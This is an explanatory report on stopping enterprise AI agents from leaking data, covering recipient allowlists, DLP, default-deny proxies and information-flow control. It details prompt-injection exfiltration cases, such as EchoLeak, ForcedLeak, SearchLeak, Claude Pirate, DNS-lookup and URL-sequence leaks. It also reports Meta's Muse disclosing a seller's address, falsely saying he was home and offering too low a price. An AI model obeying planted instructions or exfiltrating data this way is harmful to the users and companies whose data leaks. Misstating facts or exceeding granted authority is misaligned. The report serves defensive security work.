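The number of planted cases is also a problem because they add review time. Becker and colleagues planted one case for every five real ones. At that rate, 1,000 real requests would need 200 planted ones, adding about 1.8 hours of review time with the consequence screen. Chen and Howe used far more, about seven for every ten real cases.

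Other simple remedies have a weaker record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which neither forcing people to answer more slowly nor having two people search together helped them find rare targets. Only bursts of trials in which targets appeared often, with feedback, helped, and these also increased false alarms. A button that stays grey for five seconds is therefore unlikely to help much. A second approver may also add less than a company expects, since Chen and Howe note that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. For payments, it would help to give the two people different jobs, with one checking the invoice and the other calling the supplier to confirm the bank details.

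Planted requests can measure detection even if they don't improve it. Mitchell and colleagues propose treating missed tests as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a change of task or more training, though they haven't tested this idea. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better. The software must prevent planted requests from running, even if a reviewer approves them.

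A few tests give only a rough estimate of how often one reviewer misses harmful requests. If a reviewer misses six of 20 planted requests, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. With 30 misses in 100 tests, the margin is about nine points. Most companies would have to combine results across a team for several months before they could tell whether a new approval screen had changed the miss rate.

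## Blocking messages and sharing to outside recipients

Because reviewers miss so many harmful requests, a company also needs limits that don't depend on human attention. One is a check on the recipients of anything the agent sends. It covers email, chat messages, calendar invitations, shared documents and replies to customers, all of which can give company data to an outsider. The check is good at blocking recipients who aren't permitted, but it does little to stop the agent from sending the wrong data to someone who is.

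### The check, step by step

After the agent proposes a call and before anything leaves, the software should:

1. List everyone who would receive the message, including copied and blind-copied recipients, people invited to a meeting, members of a chat channel and anyone who would gain access to a shared file.
2. Replace each group or mailing list with its current members.
3. Look up each person in the company directory and mark everyone who isn't an employee as an outsider.
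4. Compare each outsider's exact address with the allowlist for this task.
5. Inspect the text, attachments and linked files for sensitive content and confidentiality labels.
6. Block the call if the rules forbid a recipient or the content, hold it for a person if they leave doubt, and otherwise let it run.

For example, the invoice agent might address its email to the auditor and copy a mailing list called "finance-updates", which contains 14 employees and a former consultant. The auditor is on the allowlist, but the consultant isn't. The software should hold the whole message, because quietly dropping the consultant would mislead the user about who received it.

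Each task should have its own allowlist, rather than one list for the whole company. An auditor is a sensible recipient for an agent that summarizes invoices, but not for one that answers job applicants. The user or an administrator should set the list before the agent reads any outside text, so that a vendor's note can't cause an address to be added. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an incomplete or outdated allowlist can give an agent more access than the company intended, so each entry needs an owner and an expiry date.

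### Why the check belongs outside the prompt

A standing instruction such as "never email anyone outside the company" is easy to add and probably prevents some accidents. But an agent that follows the vendor's note may ignore that instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. Even an agent that follows the instruction usually lacks the information needed to apply it, such as who is on a mailing list today.

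The check can run in the tool server or in the mail server. The tool server can apply a separate allowlist to each task. The mail server handles every message from the account, including any the agent sends by another route, such as a script. Using both makes sense, with broad limits in the mail server and narrower ones in the tool server.

The mail server's limits work best if the agent has its own account. If the agent sends from the finance manager's account, the mail server may be unable to distinguish its messages from the manager's. A rule strict enough for the agent would then block the manager's messages too.

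### Common sending rules

| Rule | Who can receive messages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Employees | Some employees shouldn't have the data either |
| Reply only | The person who wrote in | That person may be the attacker |
| Named partners | Listed outside addresses | The content may be wrong for that partner |
| Draft without sending | Nobody, until a person sends the draft | The person may not read it carefully |
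| Volume cap | Anyone the other rules allow, up to a limit | One message can carry a whole customer list |

A reply-only rule suits customer service, but it offers little protection against a hostile customer, because someone who writes in with hidden instructions is automatically allowed to receive the answer. The company should also limit the agent to that customer's own records, so that a successful attack yields only data the customer could already get. The software should send the answer to the address it has on file and ignore any "reply-to" address, which the sender can set to anything. It should also leave out anyone the customer copied, unless someone has approved them.

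If an agent can draft messages but not send them, a person has to approve each one, and reviewers in experiments have shown weaknesses in this kind of approval. The restriction also works only if the agent has no other tool that gives outsiders access. For example, an agent that can't send email but can create a public link to a file could share the file before anyone reads the draft.

A daily cap on messages limits the damage from a runaway agent. If an agent normally answers 40 customers a day, a cap of 60 would stop it from sending a mistaken price to 5,000, though the first 60 would still get the wrong price. A message cap wouldn't stop one email with 5,000 customer records attached, so the company should also cap the amount of data the agent can send. *How to Prevent AI Agents from Exfiltrating Sensitive Data* (2026), by Cyberhaven, which sells this kind of monitoring, argues that a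 new destination or an unusual volume is a stronger warning than any single match on content. That is plausible for an agent with a steady routine, but less so for a general assistant whose work changes every day.

### Recipients who are hard to classify

**Guest accounts** let outsiders use a company's chat and shared folders. Guests often appear in the company directory, so software needs to check the type of account, not just whether a person is listed, to avoid counting guests as employees. A chat channel with even one guest is an outside recipient, and a guest who joins next month may be able to read what the agent posted today.

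Microsoft lets a business link up to five tenants, which are separate company areas in its cloud. *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) notes that a new Microsoft rule for incoming mail nevertheless treats messages from those linked tenants as external. A company that assumes "external" means the same thing throughout its software could block its own subsidiary or let in someone it meant to exclude.

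A message approved as internal can still leave the company through a forwarding rule. For example, an employee's mailbox may automatically forward everything to a private address. The mail server can prevent this by blocking automatic forwarding to outsiders or by running the check again when the forwarded copy leaves. The agent shouldn't be able to create forwarding rules, since a single call could send out every future message.

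Partner domains are too broad for most allowlists. If a company permits every address at the large accounting firm that audits it, the agent can write to thousands of people who have nothing to do with the audit. Permitting a public email provider's domain would let the agent write to anyone who opens an account there. Listing exact addresses is safer, but someone has to update the list when an auditor changes jobs.

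**Links** let an agent share data without putting it in the message. An email containing only "Here is the file" and a link passes any inspection of its text, while the file's sharing settings determine who can read it. If anyone with the link can open the file, the recipient can forward the link to others. The agent could also send a link to an empty document and fill it with invoice rows later. The software should therefore treat a change in sharing settings as a message to everyone who gains access. It should also limit links to named people, set an expiry date and repeat the content check when the file changes. Calendar invitations need similar treatment, because adding an outsider to an existing meeting can give them its description and attachments.

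### Data loss prevention for agents

Data loss prevention (DLP) software performs the fifth step of the check by inspecting content for sensitive material. It typically searches for patterns, such as card numbers, or for labels, such as "Confidential", that people or software have attached to files. Pattern matching is easy but takes little account of context. As Cyberhaven notes, a rule that searches for US Social Security numbers can't distinguish real customer records from a programmer's made-up test data. Such a rule would also miss a negotiating strategy, which has no fixed format.

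Microsoft's data loss prevention (DLP) is part of Purview, its set of data security products. According to Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types*, DLP is available for Microsoft 365 Copilot agents, agents registered in Entra, and agents built with Copilot Studio or Foundry, but not for agents in Security Copilot, Fabric, ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude Enterprise. Companies also can't apply it to consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek, according to Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture*.

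Where DLP isn't available, Microsoft advises companies to document the gap, rely mainly on detection and accept the remaining risk. For an agent that emails outsiders, it is too early to accept the risk at that point, because the company can still require the agent to send everything through a tool server that does its own checks on recipients and content.

Even a supported agent may have no DLP protection. Agent 365, which runs custom agents inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, automatically turns on auditing and data classification for each new agent, but not DLP. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* warns that policies covering only users and groups exclude agents. An administrator has to add each agent to the policy, either directly or through a security group. Until then, as Microsoft acknowledges, an agent can work for months without any policy coverage, and nothing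 alerts the company. A sensible precaution is to require that every new agent be placed in a protected group when it is created.

Labels can also be lost when an agent creates new content. According to Microsoft's Agent 365 documentation, this content doesn't inherit the labels of its sources and isn't automatically labelled or encrypted, although Microsoft promotes its tools as helping agents "inherit and honor" sensitivity labels. An agent can therefore respect the label on a confidential ledger while reading it, then write the same figures into an unlabelled file. Agents in Cyberhaven's test often moved confidential facts in much this way.

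Encryption can stop an agent from reading a file in the first place. An Agent 365 agent can open a file encrypted by a label only if the label explicitly gives that agent the rights to view and extract the contents. Permission for everyone in the organisation isn't enough. A company can use this to keep board papers away from an agent, which is more reliable than trying to recognise their contents when the agent sends them. It doesn't help with the ledger, because the invoice agent has to read it.

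Many of Microsoft's DLP rules for Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, control what the assistant can use rather than what it sends. A Microsoft notice lists restrictions on sensitive prompts, outside web searches, labelled files and emails, and email from external senders. Excluding external email removes an important source of hostile text, but an invoice agent needs to read its vendors' messages. Microsoft also supplies a default policy that checks prompts for sensitive information. The policy starts in simulation mode, where it only logs what it finds, but an administrator who sees it listed could easily assume it is already blocking prompts.

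Google Workspace also offers DLP rules for Gmail and Drive. With either supplier, a company should have the agent use its own account and tools to try to send a fake customer record to a test address, because a policy that blocks an employee's email may not cover the agent.

### The Copilot label fault

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised emails that companies had labelled confidential, even though their DLP policies should have blocked its access to them. The cause was a code error that affected messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the fault was first identified on 21 January. Microsoft confirmed it on 18 February and said it had deployed a worldwide fix, according to Intelligibberish's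 *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026).

Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That makes the fault much less serious than a leak to outsiders, but the software still broke a rule the companies had set about what the AI could process. If an agent that could also send messages had the same fault, a hostile instruction could make it send out confidential text, and only the checks on outgoing messages could stop it.

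The fault is a good reason to keep the controls on reading and sending separate, so that one error doesn't disable both. It also shows why companies should keep testing a control after setting it up. An administrator could put a fake confidential email with an unusual phrase in each mail folder, because tests that covered only the inbox would have missed this fault. Software could then regularly ask the assistant about these emails. If the phrase appeared in an answer, the control would have failed.

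### When the recipient is allowed but the content isn't

Recipient checks would let report.csv go to the auditor, who is on the allowlist. DLP might stop the file if the rows contain bank account numbers, but the same rule could block files the auditor needs, and it would miss rows with only suppliers' names and amounts. A label rule wouldn't help if the agent had created report.csv without a label.

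For a repetitive task, the company can describe the permitted content instead. It could allow only a file with two columns, category and total, and at most 20 rows. The raw rows would fail that test whatever the agent named the file. This doesn't work for a free-form letter, where the software would have to track which data the agent had used.

The same problem occurred outside a company with Muse, Meta's personal agent. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Muse accepted an offer for a keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived, replied that Robb was there, although he wasn't. The Guardian reviewed the messages and reported that the buyer waited about 20 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

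Meta first responded that investigations of similar complaints had consistently found Muse following direct instructions and correctly asking for permission (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had shown up. Later reports largely explain the disagreement. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Robb had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to Marketplace and had put his pickup address in a reply template. He had still expected Muse to check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

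EconoTimes reports that Meta found "no breach of privacy controls". That may be right in a narrow sense, but the permission was too broad to be a useful control because it covered both answering a question about a keyboard and inviting a stranger to someone's home. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse should require approval for more sensitive actions and let lower-risk ones proceed if the user has already authorised them.

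A reply-only rule would have allowed every message, because the buyer had written first. A better design would keep the address out of the template and store it where the agent couldn't access it. Ordinary software would then insert it after the seller had approved a particular buyer and time. Companies could handle an engineer's mobile number or a delivery code the same way. Robb says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer, which would help users understand what they are allowing but wouldn't separate the two decisions.

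In another message to a legitimate recipient, Muse appeared to offer a different buyer a price $100 below Robb's minimum, an error that Meta acknowledged.

### Leaks prevented and work blocked

In research by the security company BlackFog, 47% of security leaders reported that sensitive data had been exposed through an AI tool (Coker, 2026, *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*). More than half (56%) said that agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls, and 35% had written rules on what employees could put into prompts but no technical enforcement.

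BlackFog sells protection against data theft, and the 47% isn't a rate of leaks by agents, because the exposures include employees typing secrets into chatbots. To decide how strict to be, a company needs to know how many leaks a recipient check or DLP rule prevents and how much legitimate work it blocks, but the survey measures neither.

A company can estimate how often a rule would raise false alarms or miss leaks in its own messages. If it runs a new rule in simulation mode for a month, staff can review what the rule would have stopped and count the false alarms. Leaks that the rule missed won't appear in the log, so the company also needs to plant fake leaks addressed to a test mailbox and count how many get through.

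As with reviewers' refusals, most messages that a DLP rule holds will be harmless if leaks are rare. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 messages, ten of which contain a leak, and a DLP rule holds 80% of the leaks and 1% of the harmless messages. The rule would hold eight leaks and about 100 harmless messages. If it blocked them all outright, the company would lose about 12 harmless messages for each leak prevented.

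Sending the held messages to a person could work better. If reviewers used the consequence screen and made errors at the rates found in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, they would review all 108 messages in about an hour, stop about six of the eight leaks and wrongly refuse about 14 good messages. Reviewing all 10,000 messages would take about 92 hours. The rule would also raise the share of harmful messages that reviewers see from 0.1% to about 7%, which should make them more alert, judging by the research on rare targets. The rule would miss two of the ten leaks and the reviewers would miss about two more, so about four would still go out.

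## Closing the other routes by which data leaves

A recipient check can't stop an agent from sending data out by loading a web page, running a script or showing the user a picture, because these actions have no address line to check. Several of the best-documented leaks from business agents since 2025 took one of these routes.

### Routes without a recipient

An agent can leak data through the web addresses it requests. Opening a page, even an empty one, sends its full address to the site, which usually records it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can try to make an agent request an address containing private information, then read that information in the site's records.

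| Route | How the data leaves | What makes the request |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | In the address or the body of the request | The agent's web tool |
| Code the agent runs | Through a connection the code opens | The machine running the code |
| Name lookup | In the name being looked up | The same machine |
| Image or link in an answer | In the address of the image or link | The user's browser or chat app |
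| Third-party connector | In the agent's query to an outside service | The connector |
| Text field in a permitted service | In a comment, form or ticket that an outsider can read | The permitted service's tool |

Data can also leave through name lookups, which are easy to overlook. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's numeric address, and the request normally reaches a name server chosen by the site's owner. Text placed in the name therefore reaches that owner even if a firewall blocks the connection that would follow. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a post on a security research blog, describes how the coding agent leaked a project's secrets this way, using lookup commands it could run without asking the user. The model refused to contact domains known for security testing, but went ahead when the researcher used an unfamiliar one.

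### Default-deny networking

Under default-deny networking, the agent's code can reach only what the company has listed. A typical setup works like this:

1. The company runs the code in an isolated runtime, such as a container or virtual machine, with no direct connection to the internet or the office network.
2. The only way out leads to a proxy, a program that receives each request and decides whether to pass it on. A firewall outside the runtime drops everything else, including direct name lookups, so a script can't avoid the proxy by ignoring its settings.
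3. The proxy compares the request with an allowlist. A good entry names the service, the account and the operation, such as reading invoices from the company's own accounting system.
4. The firewall and proxy block internal addresses that the task doesn't need. In a cloud data centre these include the metadata endpoint, which can give any program on a server temporary credentials for the company's cloud account.
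5. The proxy logs each refusal with the session, destination and time, so that staff can spot repeated attempts.

The agent must not be able to edit the allowlist, and the company has to apply the limits to every machine the agent uses. A connector that runs outside the isolated runtime needs its own limits.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks by its own testers on various agents. Missing egress controls were one of four recurring weaknesses. Where a company had properly restricted network access, the testers couldn't connect directly to the agent's machine and had to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable. NVIDIA gives no success rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

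Network limits can also reduce the number of approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that permission prompts fell by 84% after Claude Code got a sandbox that blocks the network by default and lets the agent write only inside its workspace. This is a considerable advantage because people catch fewer harmful requests as they see more prompts.

However, isolation makes it harder for security teams to monitor an agent. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that companies' endpoint detection software can't inspect. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

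### What the proxy can see

Most web traffic is encrypted between the sender and the site. A proxy that passes it along without decrypting it can usually see the site's name, the time and the amount of data, though newer forms of encryption can hide even the name. The proxy can't see which page the agent requested, which account it used or what it uploaded. It therefore can't enforce an allowlist entry for "reading invoices", because it can distinguish reading an invoice from uploading the whole ledger to the same site only by size and timing.

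The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to enforce such an entry. The company installs its own certificate in the runtime so that the agent's software accepts the proxy in place of the real site. The proxy reads and checks the request, then encrypts it again for the site. Anthropic's hosted service for running agents already sent all outbound traffic through such a proxy in April 2026, according to Pluto Security.

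Some programs reject the substitute certificate and stop working. An attacker who broke into the proxy could also see every password and customer record that passes through it. Checking the names may be enough for an agent that only needs to read a few public websites, but an agent with access to the ledger justifies the extra work.

### Images and links in an answer

When an answer contains an image, the user's browser fetches it. The request starts on the user's computer, so it doesn't pass through the proxy around the agent's runtime. Clicking a link sends a request the same way. PromptArmor found that apps such as Slack and Telegram can send that request without a click, by loading a preview of the link as soon as the agent's reply appears.

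The software that displays the agent's answer needs its own limits. It can remove external images and links before the answer reaches the browser. It can also send the browser a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the page may load images and other material. Researchers got data past the lists that Microsoft and Salesforce used.

#### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal company data by emailing an employee (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the hostile email along with internal material and follow the email's instructions. The answer then included an image whose address contained the stolen data. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged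 to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request. That service passed the data to the attacker's server without the employee having to click anything.

Anything Copilot had in its context was exposed, including the chat history and whatever it had retrieved from mail, files and Teams. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes how the attack also got past Microsoft's filter for hostile text and its removal of outside links. Ravia's team at Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything.

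Ravia knew of no administrator setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack. A company that buys a finished assistant depends on the vendor to control what the assistant's answers can load.

#### ForcedLeak

In ForcedLeak, the hostile text arrived through a web form for enquiries from possible customers. When an employee asked Salesforce's Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions in the text, gathered customer data and put it in the address of an image. Researchers at the security company Noma demonstrated this with the email addresses of sales leads.

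Salesforce allowed images to load only from a list of domains. One of those domains had expired and was for sale, so the researchers registered it and received the data there. The list worked as written, but Salesforce no longer controlled every domain on it. According to SecurityWeek, an attack through a trusted domain would have had a good chance of going undetected.

Salesforce recovered the domain and began blocking agents from sending output to URLs not on a trusted list, according to The Hacker News (2025). TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* dates the enforcement to 8 September 2025 and says administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. An allowlist also needs regular checks that each domain still belongs to the expected owner. Software can check registration dates daily at almost no cost.

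#### Two cases from 2026

Microsoft's stated defences in July 2025 included "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" (Microsoft, 2025), but such blocking can miss new variants. A year after EchoLeak, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a new flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that let data out in much the same way. An employee who clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft page could set off a search of their own mail, calendar and files. The data went into an image address on Bing, an approved domain, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address. Copilot neutralised images in its answers only after it had finished writing them, by which time the browser had sent the request. Microsoft repaired the flaw and rated it critical.

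Spreadsheets can make outside requests too. PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes an agent from the finance software company Ramp that could edit a workbook without approval. In the demonstration, a user imported industry statistics containing hidden text and asked the agent to compare them with a confidential financial model. The agent inserted a formula that loaded an image from an outside URL containing figures from the model. PromptArmor reported this on 19 February 2026, and Ramp said it had resolved the problem on 16 March.

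Claude for Excel had nearly the same weakness even though it asked for approval, because the approval prompt didn't show the formula. Anthropic added a red warning that displays the full formula whenever the formula could contact an outside server. The warning gives reviewers the facts they need, but blocking such formulas by default would be safer for a finance team that rarely uses them.

### Addresses the agent may open

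The simplest way to stop data leaking through images is not to load any external ones. In a statement quoted by Checkmarx, a software security company, Google says that Gemini's software identifies external images and won't display them. Users lose some charts and product pictures, but most business tasks don't need them.

Web access is harder to give up. OpenAI argues that a list of reputable sites is not enough, because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere, and that a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. ChatGPT checks whether an independent index of the public web has already recorded the exact address. If it has, the agent can open the address automatically. Otherwise the agent has to look elsewhere or the user sees a warning. A new address containing a customer's bank details is very unlikely to be in the index.

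Claude's web tool had a similar rule. It could open addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on pages it had already opened. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes how a researcher, Ayush Paul, exploited the third permission in 2026. A website offered the agent a page for each letter of the alphabet and got it to spell out the user's name by opening them in order. The attack revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the site, although the agent was allowed to open every address it used. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it fetches.

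If each page offers k links and the agent follows n links in sequence, its path can encode any of k^n messages. With ten links per page, eight visits are enough to encode an eight-digit account number.

OpenAI's check could have a slower version of the same problem, because an attacker can publish pages and wait for the index to record them. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address repeatedly in one session, but says some data could still get out. These rules are good at stopping bulk theft, but the company also has to keep short secrets, such as passwords, out of the agent's context.

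### A permitted service, but the wrong account

Attackers can also use many of the services on a company's allowlist. In January 2026, Willison described a flaw in the email assistant Superhuman, which could load images from the Google domain that hosts documents. Google Forms uses the same domain and can store data from a page request. An attacker's email could therefore make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages to the attacker's form. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

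Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses that same Google domain as its example of a trusted address. A company that keeps its files in Google Drive may well need the entry. If it adds the entry, it should block images from the domain, as PromptArmor recommends for any trusted address that doesn't need to supply them. It should also avoid entries that cover every site hosting material from the public.

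Anthropic made a similar mistake by letting Claude's code tool contact Anthropic's own API, which also accepts file uploads. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed that hostile text could supply the attacker's API key and make Claude upload the user's data to the attacker's Anthropic account, up to 30 megabytes at a time. Anthropic closed the vulnerability report within an hour as out of scope, then reversed its decision five days later.

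In January 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated the same route in Claude Cowork. PromptArmor said the stolen file contained financial figures and partial US Social Security numbers. Cowork's proxy let the upload through because Anthropic's address was on the allowlist. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain gives the agent access to every function available there.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It decrypts requests to Anthropic and passes only those that carry the session's own access token, so the attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic put the proxy there because its servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from some other customer. Embrace The Red had proposed the same principle in October, that the code tool should be able to reach only the signed-in user's account.

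A company can apply limits of this kind to other services:

- **By tenant.** Microsoft and Google let a company's proxy add a marker that tells their sign-in pages which organisations' accounts to accept. This stops the agent from signing in to an attacker's storage, but not from filling in a public form that requires no sign-in.
- **By account.** The proxy can remove any credential the agent supplies and insert the company's own. The agent then never holds a key that hostile text could make it reveal, and can't use one that an attacker has planted.
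- **By operation.** The proxy can permit the agent to download a file but not upload or share one. It has to recognise the particular function, because a rule that allows all "read" requests would have let the data reach the Google form.

An agent can leak data through an account it is allowed to use if outsiders can read what it writes there. For example, if the invoice agent may comment on a supplier's orders in the company's purchasing portal, it could paste another supplier's prices into a comment. Limits on which service, account and operation the agent can use would not prevent this. The company would need to hide the comments from suppliers, limit the field to a few fixed choices or have a person check the text.

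### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode packages several of these limits into one setting. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June. It is meant for people with unusually high security needs, such as executives, and they give up a lot, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*:

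| Function | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be missing or out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers and can't fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Network access for code made in Canvas | Off |
| File downloads for analysis | Off, though users can still upload files |

Using stored pages prevents data from leaving through web browsing because no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Data can also leave through connected apps. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live connections and changes that conflict with its protections. In a company-managed workspace, it doesn't automatically turn apps off, so an administrator has to choose which apps and actions remain available.

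OpenAI advises judging each action by who could see its effects. It warns against any use of untrusted apps, and against letting even a trusted app make changes that an attacker might see. Reading from a trusted app is safer, though secrets read this way can still leave by another route. By that standard, the invoice agent's email to the auditor is high-risk, so Lockdown Mode suits an employee who asks questions about confidential files much better than an agent that has to deal with other companies.

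Lockdown Mode also has no effect on Codex, so a company would have to restrict Codex separately, using its own network setting, which has an allowlist of domains and a choice of permitted request types. Claude's code tool similarly lets a company choose no network access, a default list of sites that supply software packages, or its own list. The default list allowed uploads to the wrong Anthropic account in October 2025, so a menu option labeled "limited" isn't necessarily safe.

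### When the model has been deceived

The main argument for egress control is that it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 strongly supports this. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs.

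A filter for hostile text had little to detect, because the instruction came from the user. A person could have approved the task for the same reason, and the user in effect did so by giving the instruction. But a proxy that blocked the outside address would have stopped all 24 attempts if no other route was open.

That condition is hard to meet. In the Cowork case, the deceived agent used an address that the proxy had to allow. NVIDIA's testers also found that when the network was closed, they could often persuade an agent to reveal its credentials in the chat window. Some of those agents would answer anyone on the company's internal network, so data could also leave through the conversation. NVIDIA's remedy is to restrict who can use each agent and to keep lasting credentials where the agent can't read them.

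Egress control also does not prevent harm inside the company. An invoice agent with no internet access could still follow a malicious instruction in a vendor's note and change another supplier's bank details in the ledger. The next payment run would send the money to the attacker through the company's own bank connection, and the agent's proxy could not block the payment because it would not pass through the proxy.

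A closed agent can also pass material to an open one. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff then added a distinctive piece of text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up. Data can travel the same way. If the invoice agent saves its raw rows in a shared folder, a marketing agent with permission to publish could find them a week later and put them on the web.

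## Tracking where data came from before it is sent

Information-flow control labels data, passes the labels on to anything made from that data, and uses them to decide where the result may go. For example, if raw invoice rows kept a label wherever an agent copied them, software could stop a marketing agent from publishing them a week later. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976, and researchers have recently adapted it to agents.

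### Two labels and an inheritance rule

An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on who could have written it. A confidentiality label marks it as public or confidential. For example, a company's ledger and a vendor's private email are both confidential, but only the ledger is trusted.

An output inherits the restrictions of all its inputs. If any input is untrusted, the output is untrusted, and if any input is confidential, so is the output. Companies can replace the confidentiality label with a list of permitted readers. If R(x) and R(y) are the readers of two documents, the readers of anything made from both are

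R(x) ∩ R(y),

meaning only the people on both lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written too. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read its draft reply, so the software won't send it to Marco automatically. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the reply could go.

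The software checks the labels before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic policies. The trusted-action policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. The permitted-flow policy allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

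### Following the invoice file

For the invoice agent, the labels would develop like this:

| Step | Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the ledger | Raw invoice rows | Trusted | Finance team |
| Agent reads the vendor's note | Note | Untrusted | Finance team and vendor |
| Agent writes report.csv | Copied rows | Untrusted | Finance team |
| Agent proposes the email | report.csv as attachment | Untrusted | Finance team |

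The company permits the email tool, and the auditor is an approved recipient, but the auditor isn't a permitted reader of report.csv, so the call fails the permitted-flow policy. It also fails the trusted-action policy, because the agent chose the attachment after reading the vendor's note. Renaming the file wouldn't get around the label, which is attached to the file's contents.

The same rule would block the summary totals, because they also come from the raw rows. The company needs an exception, called declassification, that deliberately loosens a label. It could write a small program that adds up the invoices by category and outputs only the totals, then allow that output to go to the auditor. Because the program is ordinary code, the agent can't make it output the rows. The program still needs some thought, because the total for a category with only one invoice would reveal that invoice's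 amount.

A company must also decide whether a message has to satisfy both policies or only one. Some systems send a message if it satisfies either, assuming that a user who asks to send confidential data probably intends to. This rule stops the vendor's attack but not an ordinary mistake. If the agent attached the raw rows before reading any outside text, the trusted-action policy would let the email through. For an agent that handles a ledger, the permitted-flow policy should always apply.

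### Keeping outside text away from the planner

Anything in a language model's context can affect its answer, so the software usually has to give each answer the combined label of the whole context. One vendor's email would then make all the agent's later decisions untrusted. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem with a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model chooses the tool calls without seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

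Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL, which comes from Google DeepMind, enforces its rules:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from outside text, such as a reference number in the vendor's note, the quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores it.
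4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and keeps track of which values came from which.
5. Before each call, a policy written in code checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

The vendor's note can't add a step that copies the raw rows, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the note. The note could still make the quarantined model return a false reference number, so the policies have to check the right arguments. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the email tool requires a trusted subject and body but accepts a recipient's address from untrusted text. That policy could suit an agent that replies to whoever wrote in, but it would be dangerous for one that sends financial reports.

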